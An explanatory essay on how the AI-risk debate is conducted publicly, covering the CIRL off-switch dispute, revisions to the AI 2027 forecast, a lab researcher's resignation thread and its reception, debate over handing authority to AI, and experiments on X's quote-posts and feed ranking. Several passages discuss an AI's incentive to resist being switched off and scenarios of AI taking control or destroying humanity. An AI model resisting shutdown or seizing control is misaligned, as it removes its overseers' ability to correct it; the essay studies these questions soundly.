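These figures show that people did not ignore CIRL, but Hadfield-Menell was complaining that they misread it, and 500 comments can all repeat the same mistake. Lawrence Chan, who had worked at Russell's Berkeley center and later moved to the evaluation group METR, made this point more gently, guessing that the typical commenter had not read the paper, at least not without being primed against it.

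Habryka made a stronger point when he searched LessWrong for any comment in which Hadfield-Menell corrected the misreading and found none. Hadfield-Menell confirmed that he had never posted there, because he expected a hostile reception, and had explained himself in person instead. Chan then conceded that Hadfield-Menell had explained the point to him several times, starting around 2017, and that he had never written it up. Another researcher, Rohin Shah, had written that CIRL was not meant as a blueprint for a safe AI system, but Chan recalled little discussion of this on LessWrong. He estimated that someone could have improved matters substantially by spending about 25 hours using CIRL to analyze the proposals that LessWrong's readers cared about. Habryka's estimate was similar.

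### A language or a solution

In the example of the robot and the old papers, the last row of the table shows a serious defect if the off-switch game is a design for a safe robot, but a useful result if the game is a language for stating problems. Anyone can get that result by adding one option to the model, and designers can learn from it what to worry about. Someone could completely accept the objection about fully updated deference and still find CIRL valuable, as Hadfield-Menell apparently does. He said he understood the objection, and that the lesson of CIRL is that anyone who proposes a solution should explain how the machine stays suitably uncertain about its goal.

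Later researchers have used CIRL both as a tool for analysis and as an algorithm. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) uses it for analysis. It drops the assumption that the human is fully rational and finds that the robot will then leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents an exponentially faster way to solve CIRL problems, and Chan placed it closer to the view of CIRL as an algorithm.

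The two 2016 papers mostly support Hadfield-Menell. He quoted what he called their strongest claim, that machines are safer when their designers leave them suitably unsure of their goals. That is much weaker than a claim to have solved alignment, and Habryka himself called the CIRL paper "quite measured". But the critics' reading has some basis in the text. In the last lines of the CIRL paper, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that "the best solution" is to design machines that provably converge to the right purpose as they go along. A reader who remembered only that sentence could fairly think they were recommending a way to build AI.

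Habryka's main defense was that people had been answering Russell, who was far better known than his co-author. Habryka said Russell promoted CIRL in talks and letters as the framework in which people should develop AI, and never engaged with the objections to it. The claim that Russell never engaged goes too far, since he had answered Yudkowsky on Alexander's blog in 2022, as Habryka acknowledged later in the thread. But what Russell wrote there gives some support to the claim about how he promoted CIRL. He compared learning human values to writing a square-root algorithm and proving it correct, which sounds like a method for solving the problem.

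Habryka also quoted a sentence from Russell or his colleagues saying that a machine has a positive incentive to accept being switched off "if and only if it is uncertain about the human objective". The theorem in the off-switch paper also requires the human to choose well, unlike the toddler in the car, so the quoted sentence left out an important condition. Chan reported that a graduate student at Russell's center had informally polled colleagues about the 2022 exchange, and that two-thirds sided more with Yudkowsky than with Russell. Chan added that Russell's actual beliefs are more nuanced than his public statements.

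Hadfield-Menell thought a critic of CIRL should judge the paper by its contents. Habryka thought readers should use everything an author says about an idea, and gave the example of a mathematical paper on self-driving cars whose author argues in a blog post for putting the algorithm on real roads. Hadfield-Menell replied that one should then criticize the blog post. This seems right as a rule for judging the paper, but it also means that Habryka's side was entitled to criticize Russell's claims, as long as nobody attributed them to Hadfield-Menell.

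Some people apparently did, and one of his examples did not depend on Russell. He said that a 2018 workshop paper by Ryan Carey, a safety researcher, implied that an earlier paper of his had ignored the possibility that the robot's model of the human is wrong. The earlier paper had studied that possibility. This example was the best evidence for his charge because anyone could compare the two papers, but he gave it only after much argument about who had been rude to whom.

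### What people conceded

On the first day, Hadfield-Menell described academia as the engine of progress that produced the modern world. Habryka objected that industrial laboratories and companies deserve much of the credit. Before the argument about CIRL began, Hadfield-Menell called this "a very fair response" and admitted that he had overstated his case.

Chan also corrected Hadfield-Menell's claim that anyone past the first year of a PhD would see that CIRL was a framework. He said that some researchers at Russell's own center had treated it as an algorithm, as had academic reviewers, who attacked one paper about the framework for not offering a new method. The misreading was therefore not limited to LessWrong. Hadfield-Menell still said that academics had all understood the idea.

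Habryka changed his view the most on the central question. On the fourth day he wrote that he had talked the night before with Daniel Filan, another alumnus of the Berkeley center, who helped him see something he had missed in the off-switch paper. In a summary that took him more than an hour to write, Habryka granted that people had engaged little with the purpose Hadfield-Menell had in mind for CIRL, that this was sad, and that many people had probably made some kind of mistake, though he still did not expect to love the idea.

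Hadfield-Menell said he would not read the summary, which opened by disputing how far academics follow the norms he had described. He had just said that he was not making general claims about academia. Habryka responded by insulting him. The most significant update in the dispute thus came in a message that its recipient declined to read. The update was due at least as much to a private conversation with a third person as to anything on X.

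Other participants made more progress with less effort. Kulveit distinguished LessWrong's ordinary active users from an older core around MIRI and the people who defer to that core. Hadfield-Menell accepted the distinction and said several of the ordinary users had engaged with him thoughtfully. Michael Cohen, a researcher who had designed an agent that provably ranks human extinction as the worst outcome, complained that LessWrong users had shown no curiosity about it. Habryka suggested the paper was too dense and said he might try to present it more accessibly.

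The technical disagreement got the least attention. Hadfield-Menell thought that his critics assumed any advanced AI would be perfectly rational and fully informed, even about its own goal. He agreed that alignment is probably impossible on that assumption and wanted people to question it, but he called it a religious conviction, which is a poor way to invite someone to defend it. Habryka, in a side reply, doubted that one can measure "goal uncertainty" in modern machine learning systems or that it would be good to optimize for. Another participant said that CIRL has limited use because companies do not train today's leading models that way. Alexander had explained a similar objection in 2022, and Russell's reply to it is that future systems may combine deep learning with more programmable methods. Hadfield-Menell told the participant that they did not understand the idea and were not a serious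 person.

Hadfield-Menell and Habryka spent much of their time arguing about whether academics ignore authorship when they judge a paper. Hadfield-Menell even asked Grok, X's built-in chatbot. A commenter, Damon Sasi, pointed out that Hadfield-Menell had asked it about who writes a paper, while Habryka was talking about what authors say about a paper afterward.

On the last day, Hadfield-Menell said he had wanted to have one of these arguments in public so that more people would know what they are like, and by that standard he succeeded. Chan said Twitter seemed even better designed than LessWrong to prevent good conversation between people with different intellectual commitments.

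### Why readers needed a transcript

Many people told the participants that they had found the exchange informative but had missed important parts of it. This happened because conversations on X branch: any post can receive several replies, and each reply can start its own conversation. A reader who opens one post sees what came before it and some of what came after, but not the other branches. The exchange about CIRL split into at least six further arguments, some of which split again. Hadfield-Menell might concede a point to one person while disputing it with another.

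Someone eventually assembled the branches into an edited transcript of about 27,000 words. The editor chose an order for the branches, moved short ones into notes, joined consecutive posts and left out many replies that merely stated a position. He also omitted an entire earlier day, partly because its main example had not held up. These decisions were sensible, but a reader of the transcript cannot easily check them, and they make it one person's account of the argument.

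X kept the posts, and defenders of public argument value such a record, but it was of little use to anyone who could not put the posts in order. Making them readable took hours of unpaid work, which few disputes will get. A comment thread on LessWrong also branches, but it keeps every branch on one page, which is partly why Habryka kept asking for a link to such a thread.

Branching also gives an advantage to whoever starts the next thread. Hadfield-Menell opened each day with a new post to his followers, and on the fourth day he summarized Habryka's view as being that he had deserved to feel unwelcome. In the replies, Habryka denied saying this and made his concession about CIRL. A follower who read only the opening post would have seen the accusation but not the denial or the concession.

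## What happens to people who revise or state a view in public

Oliver Habryka conceded his point about CIRL deep in a branching thread, where few people can have seen it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and the lead author of *AI 2027*, revised his views in front of a much larger audience. In November 2025, seven months after publishing the scenario, he posted on X that progress was somewhat slower than it described. He added that the authors' own timelines had been longer than 2027 from the start and were now a bit longer still. His usual answer was now around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty.

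Daniel Kokotajlo changed his forecast after watching what happened, which is what defenders of public argument hope to see. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, replied that a person who calls a forecast "AI 2027" and soon afterward expects 2030 should change the name. Gary Marcus also objected to the title. Kokotajlo answered that his median, the date by which he thought the event as likely as not to have happened, was already later than 2027 when the scenario came out, and a footnote on its front page did give the later date.

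### What was fair in the criticism

The defense makes sense because a forecaster's most likely year can differ from their median. Suppose a forecaster gives a 15% chance that human-level AI arrives in 2026, 22% for 2027 and 15% for 2028, and spreads the other 48% thinly over later years. The most likely single year is 2027, so a scenario that has to follow one path could reasonably use it. But the median is 2028, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%, and the forecaster thinks there is a 63% chance that human-level AI won't arrive by the end of 2027.

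It was still reasonable for Krishnan to ask the authors to publicize the correction as widely as the title, which had brought them a lot of attention. Readers remember the year in a title, and most of them never see a footnote. The title was not meant to mislead, though. The authors finished their draft in December 2024, and Kokotajlo later said he had honestly thought the timeline was that short. His estimate changed while they were editing.

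A tougher criticism is that Kokotajlo's forecasts keep receding, which would make them useless. In mid-2025, his median forecast was the end of 2028, and he said that his timelines had lengthened by about a year over the previous year. The predicted date was therefore about as far away as it had been a year earlier, and by November it was farther away. But one year is too short a record to establish a pattern, and his estimates had not been getting later between 2020 and 2024.

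Critics who ridiculed Kokotajlo for revising his forecast were wrong to treat the revision itself as a failure, because a forecaster who pays attention will usually have to change an estimate. Anyone who compared the title of AI 2027 with the new date also saw a slip of three years, although Kokotajlo's own median had moved by less than that.

In January 2026, newspapers reported an update to *AI 2027* that put fully autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034. The update gave no new date for the end of humanity, but the Irish Examiner's headline, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, implies that it did. The article's first sentence says more accurately that Kokotajlo now expects it to take longer before AI systems can code autonomously and so speed up their own development. The article then describes a scenario in which a superintelligence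 destroys humanity, but doesn't mention that *AI 2027* has a second ending in which people survive.

A few months before Kokotajlo's post, one critic of the scenario predicted that people would either forget it by 2028 or cite its failure as a reason to dismiss other warnings. Jensen Huang of Nvidia has since made a general version of that argument. Scribner (2026) reports in *Enough predictions* that Huang told the podcaster Ezra Klein that the track record of AI doomers is "literally horrible". Huang did not appear to distinguish people who had corrected their forecasts from those who had not.

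### What Coxon claimed

Jacob Coxon had less to lose from a wrong date, because his own forecast said only "soon", and the one deadline he mentioned was a belief he attributed to other people. On September 8, 2026, he posted seven times on X to announce that he had left Anthropic. He had spent about three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, mostly at OpenAI. The first post accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The rest of the thread made several different kinds of claim:

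- a forecast that AI systems will soon be able to hack anything, transform any field overnight and acquire real power and resources;
- testimony that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that many executives sound calmer in the press than in private;
- an explanation of why they continue, which is that many at OpenAI have not absorbed the stakes, while people at Anthropic think nobody else will act responsibly;
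- a judgment that private companies should not start this "endgame" without extraordinary confidence that no better path exists;
- a proposal for coordination, possibly including a temporary ban on making models more capable.

Only the forecast is plainly technical. Coxon implied a second technical claim when he asked lab researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence "without a rigorous understanding of its mind". He did not explain how such a system would kill everyone. In the thread he mainly reported what insiders think, which he was well placed to do.

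As people repeated his claims, they changed them. Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, objects that a warning about what could happen easily turns into a date. A forecast of dangerous capabilities by 2030, the essay points out, is different from a forecast that companies will deploy those systems, that the systems will defeat every safeguard and that humanity will be gone by then, and each step needs its own argument.

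Sympathetic readers distorted the thread too. In *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity*, Osterhout (2026) urges people to read all of it, then summarizes it as saying that the companies' leaders are doing nothing about the danger. But Coxon had written that people at Anthropic understand the stakes well. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) summarizes it better, saying that Coxon thought the safety work inadequate to the pressure the companies are under but did not call it fake.

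Many people may never have read past Coxon's opening accusation. Two days after he posted, his first post had more than 100 million views, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). His third post, which contained the testimony about what insiders believe, had 24.1 million in a copy reproduced that same day in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Views are a crude measure, but on these figures the post with the most important claim had less than a quarter as many views as the first.

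### Colleagues who agreed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied in a quote-post 83 minutes after the thread began. He said Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. He also wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed the account, and Lichtenberg quotes Benton calling it "broadly accurate". Anna Wang, also at Anthropic, wrote that her peers commonly felt this way and that there was no viable scientific plan for the risks of self-improving AI.

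People who could check Coxon's testimony did so publicly within about a day. That makes it better evidence than the economist anecdote in the argument about CIRL, which readers had to take on one man's word. The response also supports the suspicion that some researchers keep their worries to themselves until somebody else speaks. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) borrows the term "preference cascade" for this, meaning that people reveal a private opinion once they see others doing so.

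The replies can't show how common the opinion is, because an employee who thought the risk was tiny had little reason to contradict a departing colleague in front of millions of people. The numbers in the replies were not measurements. As Stanciuc notes, Hubinger was giving a personal estimate, and he did not say in the post how he arrived at it.

Blunt replies traveled farther than careful ones. Zeteo collected the posts with their view counts:

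| Who | What the post said | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger (Anthropic) | Coxon is correct; above 10% within a decade; no plan yet | 40.2 million |
| Anna Wang (Anthropic) | A common sentiment among peers; no viable scientific plan | 2.01 million |
| Drake Thomas (Anthropic) | Staff are frightened, and this is not marketing | 1.01 million |
| Jason Wolfe (OpenAI) | Unsure of the odds of literal extinction, but AI could go badly in many ways | 506,000 |

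Hubinger got about 80 times as many views as Wolfe, who had declined to give a probability because he did not have one. Wolfe gained no visible benefit from his caution, but the comparison is imperfect because Hubinger was more senior, posted three hours earlier and was quoting Coxon directly, while Wolfe was quoting Hubinger.

Zeteo also mocked the people it quoted, though it clearly thought they were right to sound the alarm. It asked what had taken them all so long, asked under Hubinger's post whether producing the missing plan wasn't his job, and joked about Wolfe's hedged reply. Employees who admitted they were worried therefore risked ridicule both from people who shared the worry and from people who thought it absurd. Hamiel (2026), one of the latter, wrote in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory* that Coxon was "huffing the fumes".

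Some critics attacked Coxon's standing. The political scientist Ian Bremmer expressed surprise that Coxon could be so definite "after six weeks on the job". People dispute how long Coxon had been at Anthropic, but either way the figure leaves out his years at OpenAI, where much of what he described took place. Bremmer's reply drew about 20,000 views, far fewer than an endorsement did in this case.

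### What the heads of the labs disputed

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN on September 13 that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". The day before, he had published an essay calling for pacing the development of AI. Comparing the essay with the thread, paddo finds that the two men agree about the danger but not the remedy. Coxon thought a temporary ban on improving capabilities might be necessary, while Amodei wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

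OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a position close to Amodei's. He wrote on X that progress would remain rapid but should be slower than it could be, because safety work requires real sacrifices that are worth making. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

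None of these statements addressed Coxon's forecast that AI will soon be able to hack anything or transform any field overnight. Amodei and Altman seem to have accepted something like it and argued about policy. Their policy disagreement depends on how much extra time alignment researchers would need and whether pacing would provide it, a technical question that none of them answered in public. Coxon's ban is unnecessary if a modest slowdown is enough, but pacing only delays the danger if the problem takes decades.

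It is too harsh to say, as paddo does, that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and ABC News reports that Amodei's plan includes offices, badges and company laptops for them. But it is hard to credit the thread with these commitments. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had already signed a letter in July asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI, and OpenAI had set out its own proposals days before Amodei's essay appeared.

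The thread's huge audience doesn't show that its argument was better than those in earlier warnings, either. Lichtenberg counts at least four earlier departures or mass statements over safety since 2023. Jan Leike's 2024 resignation from OpenAI, with much the same message, drew 6.1 million views. According to paddo, the difference was that senior colleagues confirmed Coxon's account. Timing may also have helped, since AI models had recently attacked the developer site Hugging Face. Press coverage helped too. The *Wall Street Journal* had an exclusive with Coxon ready 18 minutes before he posted.

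### Marcus and Huang

Gary Marcus engaged with the substance more than anyone else, in his blog post *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He first defended Coxon against false claims about his career and an unsupported charge that he was a Democratic operative. He accepted the testimony about what people at the labs believe, but treated whether they are right as a separate question, arguing that technical skill does not make someone an expert on how the world works.

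Marcus objects to the last step of the argument. Even if machines become superintelligent, which he expects eventually, and want to take over, which he does not expect soon, one still has to explain how they would kill every human being. He says he has never seen anyone do this convincingly, and he notes that Coxon had not spelled out an argument at all.

A safety researcher could reply that an AI system need not kill everyone to cause an irreversible catastrophe, since permanently taking control would be enough. This weakens Marcus's objection as a reason to relax, but it does not answer him on extinction, the outcome Hubinger had put a number on. Marcus at least makes a claim that readers can dispute. He also blames "Doomers" for making the labs richer, saying that whenever they raise the alarm, investors put in billions more. He offers no evidence for this claim, and it has no bearing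 on what AI will be able to do.

Huang mostly disputed whether anyone should be making such predictions. He told CBS that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending in 2030, as Hong (2026), in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, reports. He added that he did not know the motives of the people raising the alarm but that they must have some. Nvidia sells the chips that the labs use to build AI, so anyone who wants to argue from motives can do the same to him. (A line in which Huang supposedly called the thread "outlandish" also circulated, but paddo could find no original source for it.)

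Huang's better argument was about evidence. When Klein asked about Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes societal collapse, Huang said it was "not grounded on science". Hinton had largely conceded this a month earlier when, according to Scribner, he called such figures a "wild guess" because there was too little evidence to calculate a precise probability. The two men agree that the estimate is poorly supported, but disagree about what to do without a firm one. An estimate of zero would need more evidence than one of 10%, because it rules the event out.

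Time will barely help to settle this. Suppose a reader thinks that Hubinger's 10% and a figure of zero are equally likely to be the right one for the coming decade. If the decade passes safely, the reader's confidence in zero should become

0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.53

Ten years of waiting would move the reader from 50% to 53%. If the catastrophe happened, no one would be left to correct the record. Kokotajlo's scenario described what AI systems would be able to do at particular times, so people could compare it with events after seven months. He was embarrassed because he had made claims that could be shown to be wrong. Hubinger and Huang were much less likely to be shown wrong, although they were talking about a much larger event.

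Huang may have revised his view without explaining why, but it probably changed less than an excerpt from his CBS interview suggested. Dina (2026), working from that excerpt in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, points out that Huang now wanted the industry to go as fast as it could. Shortly before, he had declined to call fears about AI a hoax and had said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. Hong, writing after the whole interview aired, quotes Huang as saying "We should go as fast as we can, but not faster than we should". Huang also called concerns about safety legitimate and wanted companies to put engineers on them.

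### Governing people and completing tasks

By November 2026, the heads of the labs were arguing about what people should let a superintelligent AI decide. After Anthropic announced a mathematical breakthrough, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote on X that "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said he wanted people to keep control over the future, though neither of them named Anthropic.

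In *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, an Axios report published on November 25, Mills (2026) cited people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic. They said some employees had reached a consensus that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. Critics told Mills this could lead people to forfeit free will. Supporters answered that people have good reason to drive less once self-driving cars are demonstrably safer than human drivers.

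Mills also relied on Amodei's own statements. In February, Amodei had said that people would really want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In 2024, he had suggested that AI systems might one day lead research and give orders to humans, and had described a possible economy in which AI distributes resources according to what it thinks is worth rewarding in people. But Mills also reported that Amodei had said there would be many cases in which people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions, and that an Anthropic spokesperson pointed to his public support for human control.

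Amodei replied the same day in a long post on X. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that the report had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He rejected the first, saying that people should not trade self-determination for efficiency. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Amodei called his view of the second "mixed". He would consider limits on using AI to build the next AI systems without enough supervision, and slower deployment where people need time to adapt to losing jobs.

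The two sides agree on more than the headlines implied. Altman and Amodei both called handing society over to AI "a terrible idea", so Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, suggests that the executives may be less divided in practice than they sound.

But some of Amodei's examples don't fit the distinction well. An AI system that decides how to distribute a country's resources is both completing a task and governing. His critics could reasonably say that people might lose control of society by handing over one sensible task at a time, without ever voting to be ruled. The historian Yuval Noah Harari has a similar worry, that within 20 years nobody will understand finance or politics any longer. The dispute seems to depend mainly on the causal question of whether piecemeal automation has that effect, but the exchange ended before anyone argued it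 through.

Amodei instead questioned his competitors' motives. He accused unnamed chief executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" for repeating phrases like "human control" while building the same kind of products as everyone else. According to Constantin, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, sided with him against the slogans. The charge is partly justified, since the public can't learn what any company will do from a slogan that every company can endorse. But it also applies to Amodei, who, like them, has a company to promote and a political backlash to worry about. Axios stood by its report, and its spokesperson told Castro that the story had covered Anthropic's response at length.

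### Why the famous cases mislead

Public attention was useful in each episode. Kokotajlo had to explain his median, lab employees confirmed Coxon's account, and Amodei set out a boundary that others can now test. But only Kokotajlo is on record as updating a technical belief, and he did so because of what he saw AI systems doing, while the replies he got were about his title. Coxon's colleagues disclosed opinions they already held, and Amodei said he was clarifying his position, not changing it.

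These episodes suggest that people are penalized more for being precise than for being wrong. Anyone who names a year can miss it, while someone who says that AI "could" be catastrophic, or that humans must stay in control, never has to issue a correction. If researchers notice this, they have a reason to make vaguer claims, which make it harder to find cruxes. That incentive doesn't show that researchers have become vaguer, and Kokotajlo did not. He and his co-authors gave new dates after they were mocked.

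Three famous episodes are also a poor guide to what usually happens, because reporters are more likely to cover revisions that attract ridicule. Suppose people working on AI publicly revise their views 1,000 times in a year, and 50 of those revisions are ridiculed. If reporters cover half of the ridiculed revisions and 1% of the rest, they will write about 25 that were ridiculed and about 10 that were not. Roughly seven in ten reported revisions would then involve ridicule, compared with one in twenty overall. These figures are invented to illustrate a real bias. Hadfield-Menell's admission that he had overstated his case for academia did him no harm, and no newspaper covered it.

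Another source of bias is that people who expect ridicule may not post at all, so some of the harm goes uncounted. Several of the employees who backed Coxon had evidently held their opinions for some time before he resigned, and the replies don't show how many others still thought it safer to stay quiet.

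## What experiments show about quote-posts, feeds and meeting opponents

Famous episodes can't show how X itself affects people, because nobody knows how the same people would have argued elsewhere. Experiments can get closer by randomly choosing who sees fewer hostile posts, for example, or who follows an opponent. Any later difference between the groups is then probably due to that change.

These experiments tested ordinary users, nearly all American, on party politics or climate change, and none tested AI researchers. They measured different things that people tend to call "polarization". Some researchers measured affective polarization, which is dislike of people on the other side. Others measured opinions about policy, and one team measured whether people drew the right conclusion from a graph. People can grow angrier at opponents without changing their beliefs, or the reverse.

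### Quote-posts

Eugen Rochko kept quote-posts out of Mastodon for years because he thought they tempt people to perform for their followers, and many people blame the feature for the tone of arguments on X. Hilda Bastian, who writes about scientific evidence, had often heard that nobody had studied it, but she found and reviewed 37 studies in PLOS Blogs' *Quote Tweeting* (2023). She concluded that quote-posts are not a major channel for abuse. Most incivility on Twitter came through replies and hashtags, and from a small minority of users.

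Quote-posts are also less common and less angry than their reputation suggests. They make up around 10% of tweets, and most agree with the quoted post or are neutral. Disagreement is more common on contested subjects, appearing in 25% of quote-posts about Covid vaccines, 33% of English-language ones about Israel and Palestine, and 58% of those quoting US politicians in 2015.

A rough comparison of two studies suggests that replies are several times as common among abusive tweets as among tweets in general, while quote-posts are about equally common in both. Jiménez-Durán (2022) examined about 6,000 tweets from 2020, nearly all of which contained slurs about disability. About 79% were replies and 7% were quote-posts. In a sample of English tweets from February 2020, Kratzke (2020) found that 17% were replies and 8% were quote-posts. The comparison is rough because the two researchers collected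 their samples in different ways.

The direct evidence on incivility in quote-posts is mixed. Garimella (2016) found fewer insults in quote-posts than in replies to US politicians, soon after Twitter introduced the feature. Oh (2022), in a thesis on 7.7 million tweets about abortion in Ireland and the United States, found more incivility in quote-posts and retweets than in replies. Bastian treats the thesis as an outlier and suggests that the intensity of the subject may explain it. AI risk is also an intense subject, at least for people who think it could kill everyone, so Oh's findings may be more relevant to it than a study in which German politicians congratulated their colleagues.

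None of the 37 studies could show whether quote-posts cause pile-ons, in which a crowd attacks one person at once, which leaves a gap in the evidence on dunking in particular. Suppose an accelerationist with a large following quotes a safety researcher with a mild joke, and hundreds of followers click through to insult the researcher. Someone counting insults by format would record a civil quote-post and hundreds of abusive replies. So the finding that abuse comes mainly through replies doesn't rule out that quote-posts sent people there.

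*To Reply or to Quote* (Zade, Williams and colleagues, 2024) compared how people use replies and quote-posts. The researchers took 340 responses to tweets about special counsel Robert Mueller's testimony to Congress in July 2019 and coded each one by hand. Half were replies and half were quote-posts, and within each format half came from the original author's political side and half from the other.

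| | Replies | Quote-posts |
|---|---|---|
| Addressed the original author | 73.5% | 43.3% |
| Broadcast the message to a different audience | 26.5% | 56.7% |
| Reframed the topic | 46% | 34% |

Rochko was right about the audience, although more than two in five quote-posts still addressed the person quoted. People who quoted an opponent were more likely to include evidence against the opponent's claim than people who quoted an ally were to include any evidence. Zade and colleagues found no such difference in replies. The evidence against opponents' claims should please someone who wants errors corrected in front of many readers. The drawback is that followers see evidence against the other camp and mostly approval of their own.

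People chose their own format in this study, so it can't show that quoting made anyone look for evidence. Someone who already had a damning document may have chosen to quote so that more people would see it. Twitter's test in 2020 suggests the format has little effect by itself. The company prompted users to add a comment before they shared a post, hoping they would think before sharing. About 45% of the additional quote-posts contained a single word, and Twitter dropped the prompt.

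Given these studies, removing quote-posts is unlikely to make arguments about AI much more polite. The studies provide less evidence about whether it would help people find a crux, since none of the researchers tested whether people who quote an opponent understand that opponent less well than people who reply do.

### Which posts the ranking picks

A feed could make arguments worse by selecting hostile posts, even if people wrote nothing differently. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants rated all of them in random order. Without the tweets from followed accounts as a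 comparison, a hostile feed might just reflect participants' choice to follow hostile people.

The tweets that the ranking picked expressed 0.24 standard deviations more hostility toward the other political side and 0.47 more anger. (A standard deviation measures how widely the ratings spread. On a bell curve, a shift of 0.24 moves something from the middle to about the 59th percentile, and 0.47 to about the 68th.) Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Participants also said the political tweets the ranking picked made them feel worse about the other side, by 0.17.

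Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets in the ranked feed, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological selection. Stuart Russell told Yann LeCun in 2019 that feeds built to maximize clicks had the wrong objective. This result supports him, although his own center at Berkeley paid for the research.

One possible remedy is to rank posts by what people say they want to see. When Milli and colleagues simulated this, the feed became less angry and less hostile, but almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, and fewer tweets by the other side appeared. If people in the AI debate have similar tastes, this kind of feed would show a safety researcher fewer posts by skeptics and about as many attacks on them.

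### A week with fewer hostile posts

Participants in that audit rated their feelings right after reading each tweet, and those feelings may not last an hour. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues instead changed what people saw on X for a week. They did not need X's cooperation, because participants installed a browser extension that reordered the "For you" feed as it loaded.

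In the summer of 2024, before a presidential election, researchers used a language model to score each political post for eight attitudes, such as hatred of the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. They treated a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. In one experiment, with 727 people, they pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group. In another, with 529 people, they added hostile posts that matched the reader's politics. The other participants kept their usual feeds.

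On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer toward the other party, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. The 95% intervals are 0.15 to 4.06 and 0.17 to 4.79, so both effects could be close to zero. They seem larger beside Piccardi and colleagues' estimate that American partisans took about three years to cool toward each other by that much.

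Participants viewed an average of 158 posts a day, and about 10.6% of the posts in their feeds were hostile, which works out to about 17 a day. The treatment removed roughly nine out of ten of those, so seeing about 100 fewer hostile posts over a week raised warmth by two degrees. Anger and sadness while scrolling changed by four to five points out of 100, but the researchers found no difference in emotions when they asked again afterward. Makin, a science journalist, reports another researcher's view that the effect on warmth could fade or build up over time.

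This is good evidence that reading hostile posts makes people like their opponents a little less. In the second experiment, the added posts came from the reader's own side, so readers came to like their opponents less without seeing them do anything. If the same happens in arguments about AI, someone who reads only allies mocking skeptics could come to dislike skeptics without reading any.

The experiment gives less support to the former product-growth worker's claim that the algorithm rewards the most extreme version of an idea. Political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. This seems to conflict with what Milli and colleagues found about anger, but both results can be true, because a post can be angry without expressing four of the eight attitudes, and because the ranking may favor politics more than extremism.

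### Seven weeks on an assigned feed

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned American users of X to its algorithmic "For you" feed or its chronological "Following" feed and paid them to stay on it (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). After about seven weeks, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

The assigned feed had little or no effect on affective polarization. Switching the algorithm on or off changed the researchers' combined measure of partisanship and dislike by less than 0.01 standard deviations, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out all but very small effects.

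Opinions about current events did change. About 1,200 of the participants had been using the chronological feed. Those switched to the algorithm became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the sample to about the 55th percentile. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely than those who stayed on the chronological feed to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to hold a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. But switching the algorithm off for people who had been using it did not move their opinions back.

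Gauthier and colleagues attribute this lopsided result to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed posts by news organizations 58% less often than the chronological feed did, and posts by political activists 27% more often. People new to the algorithm began following conservative activists, and people who left it kept following the accounts they already followed. The researchers acknowledge that people who choose a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways no survey recorded, which could instead explain the result.

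Piccardi and colleagues changed how people felt about the other party and Gauthier and colleagues did not, probably because Piccardi's team made a much bigger change to what people read. They removed about 90% of the most hostile posts. In Gauthier's study, moving from the chronological feed to X's algorithm raised the share of political posts only from 46.5% to 50.2%, and people on either feed still saw any hostile posts from accounts they followed. So the hostile posts do some harm, but X's ranking in 2023 seems to have added little to that harm.

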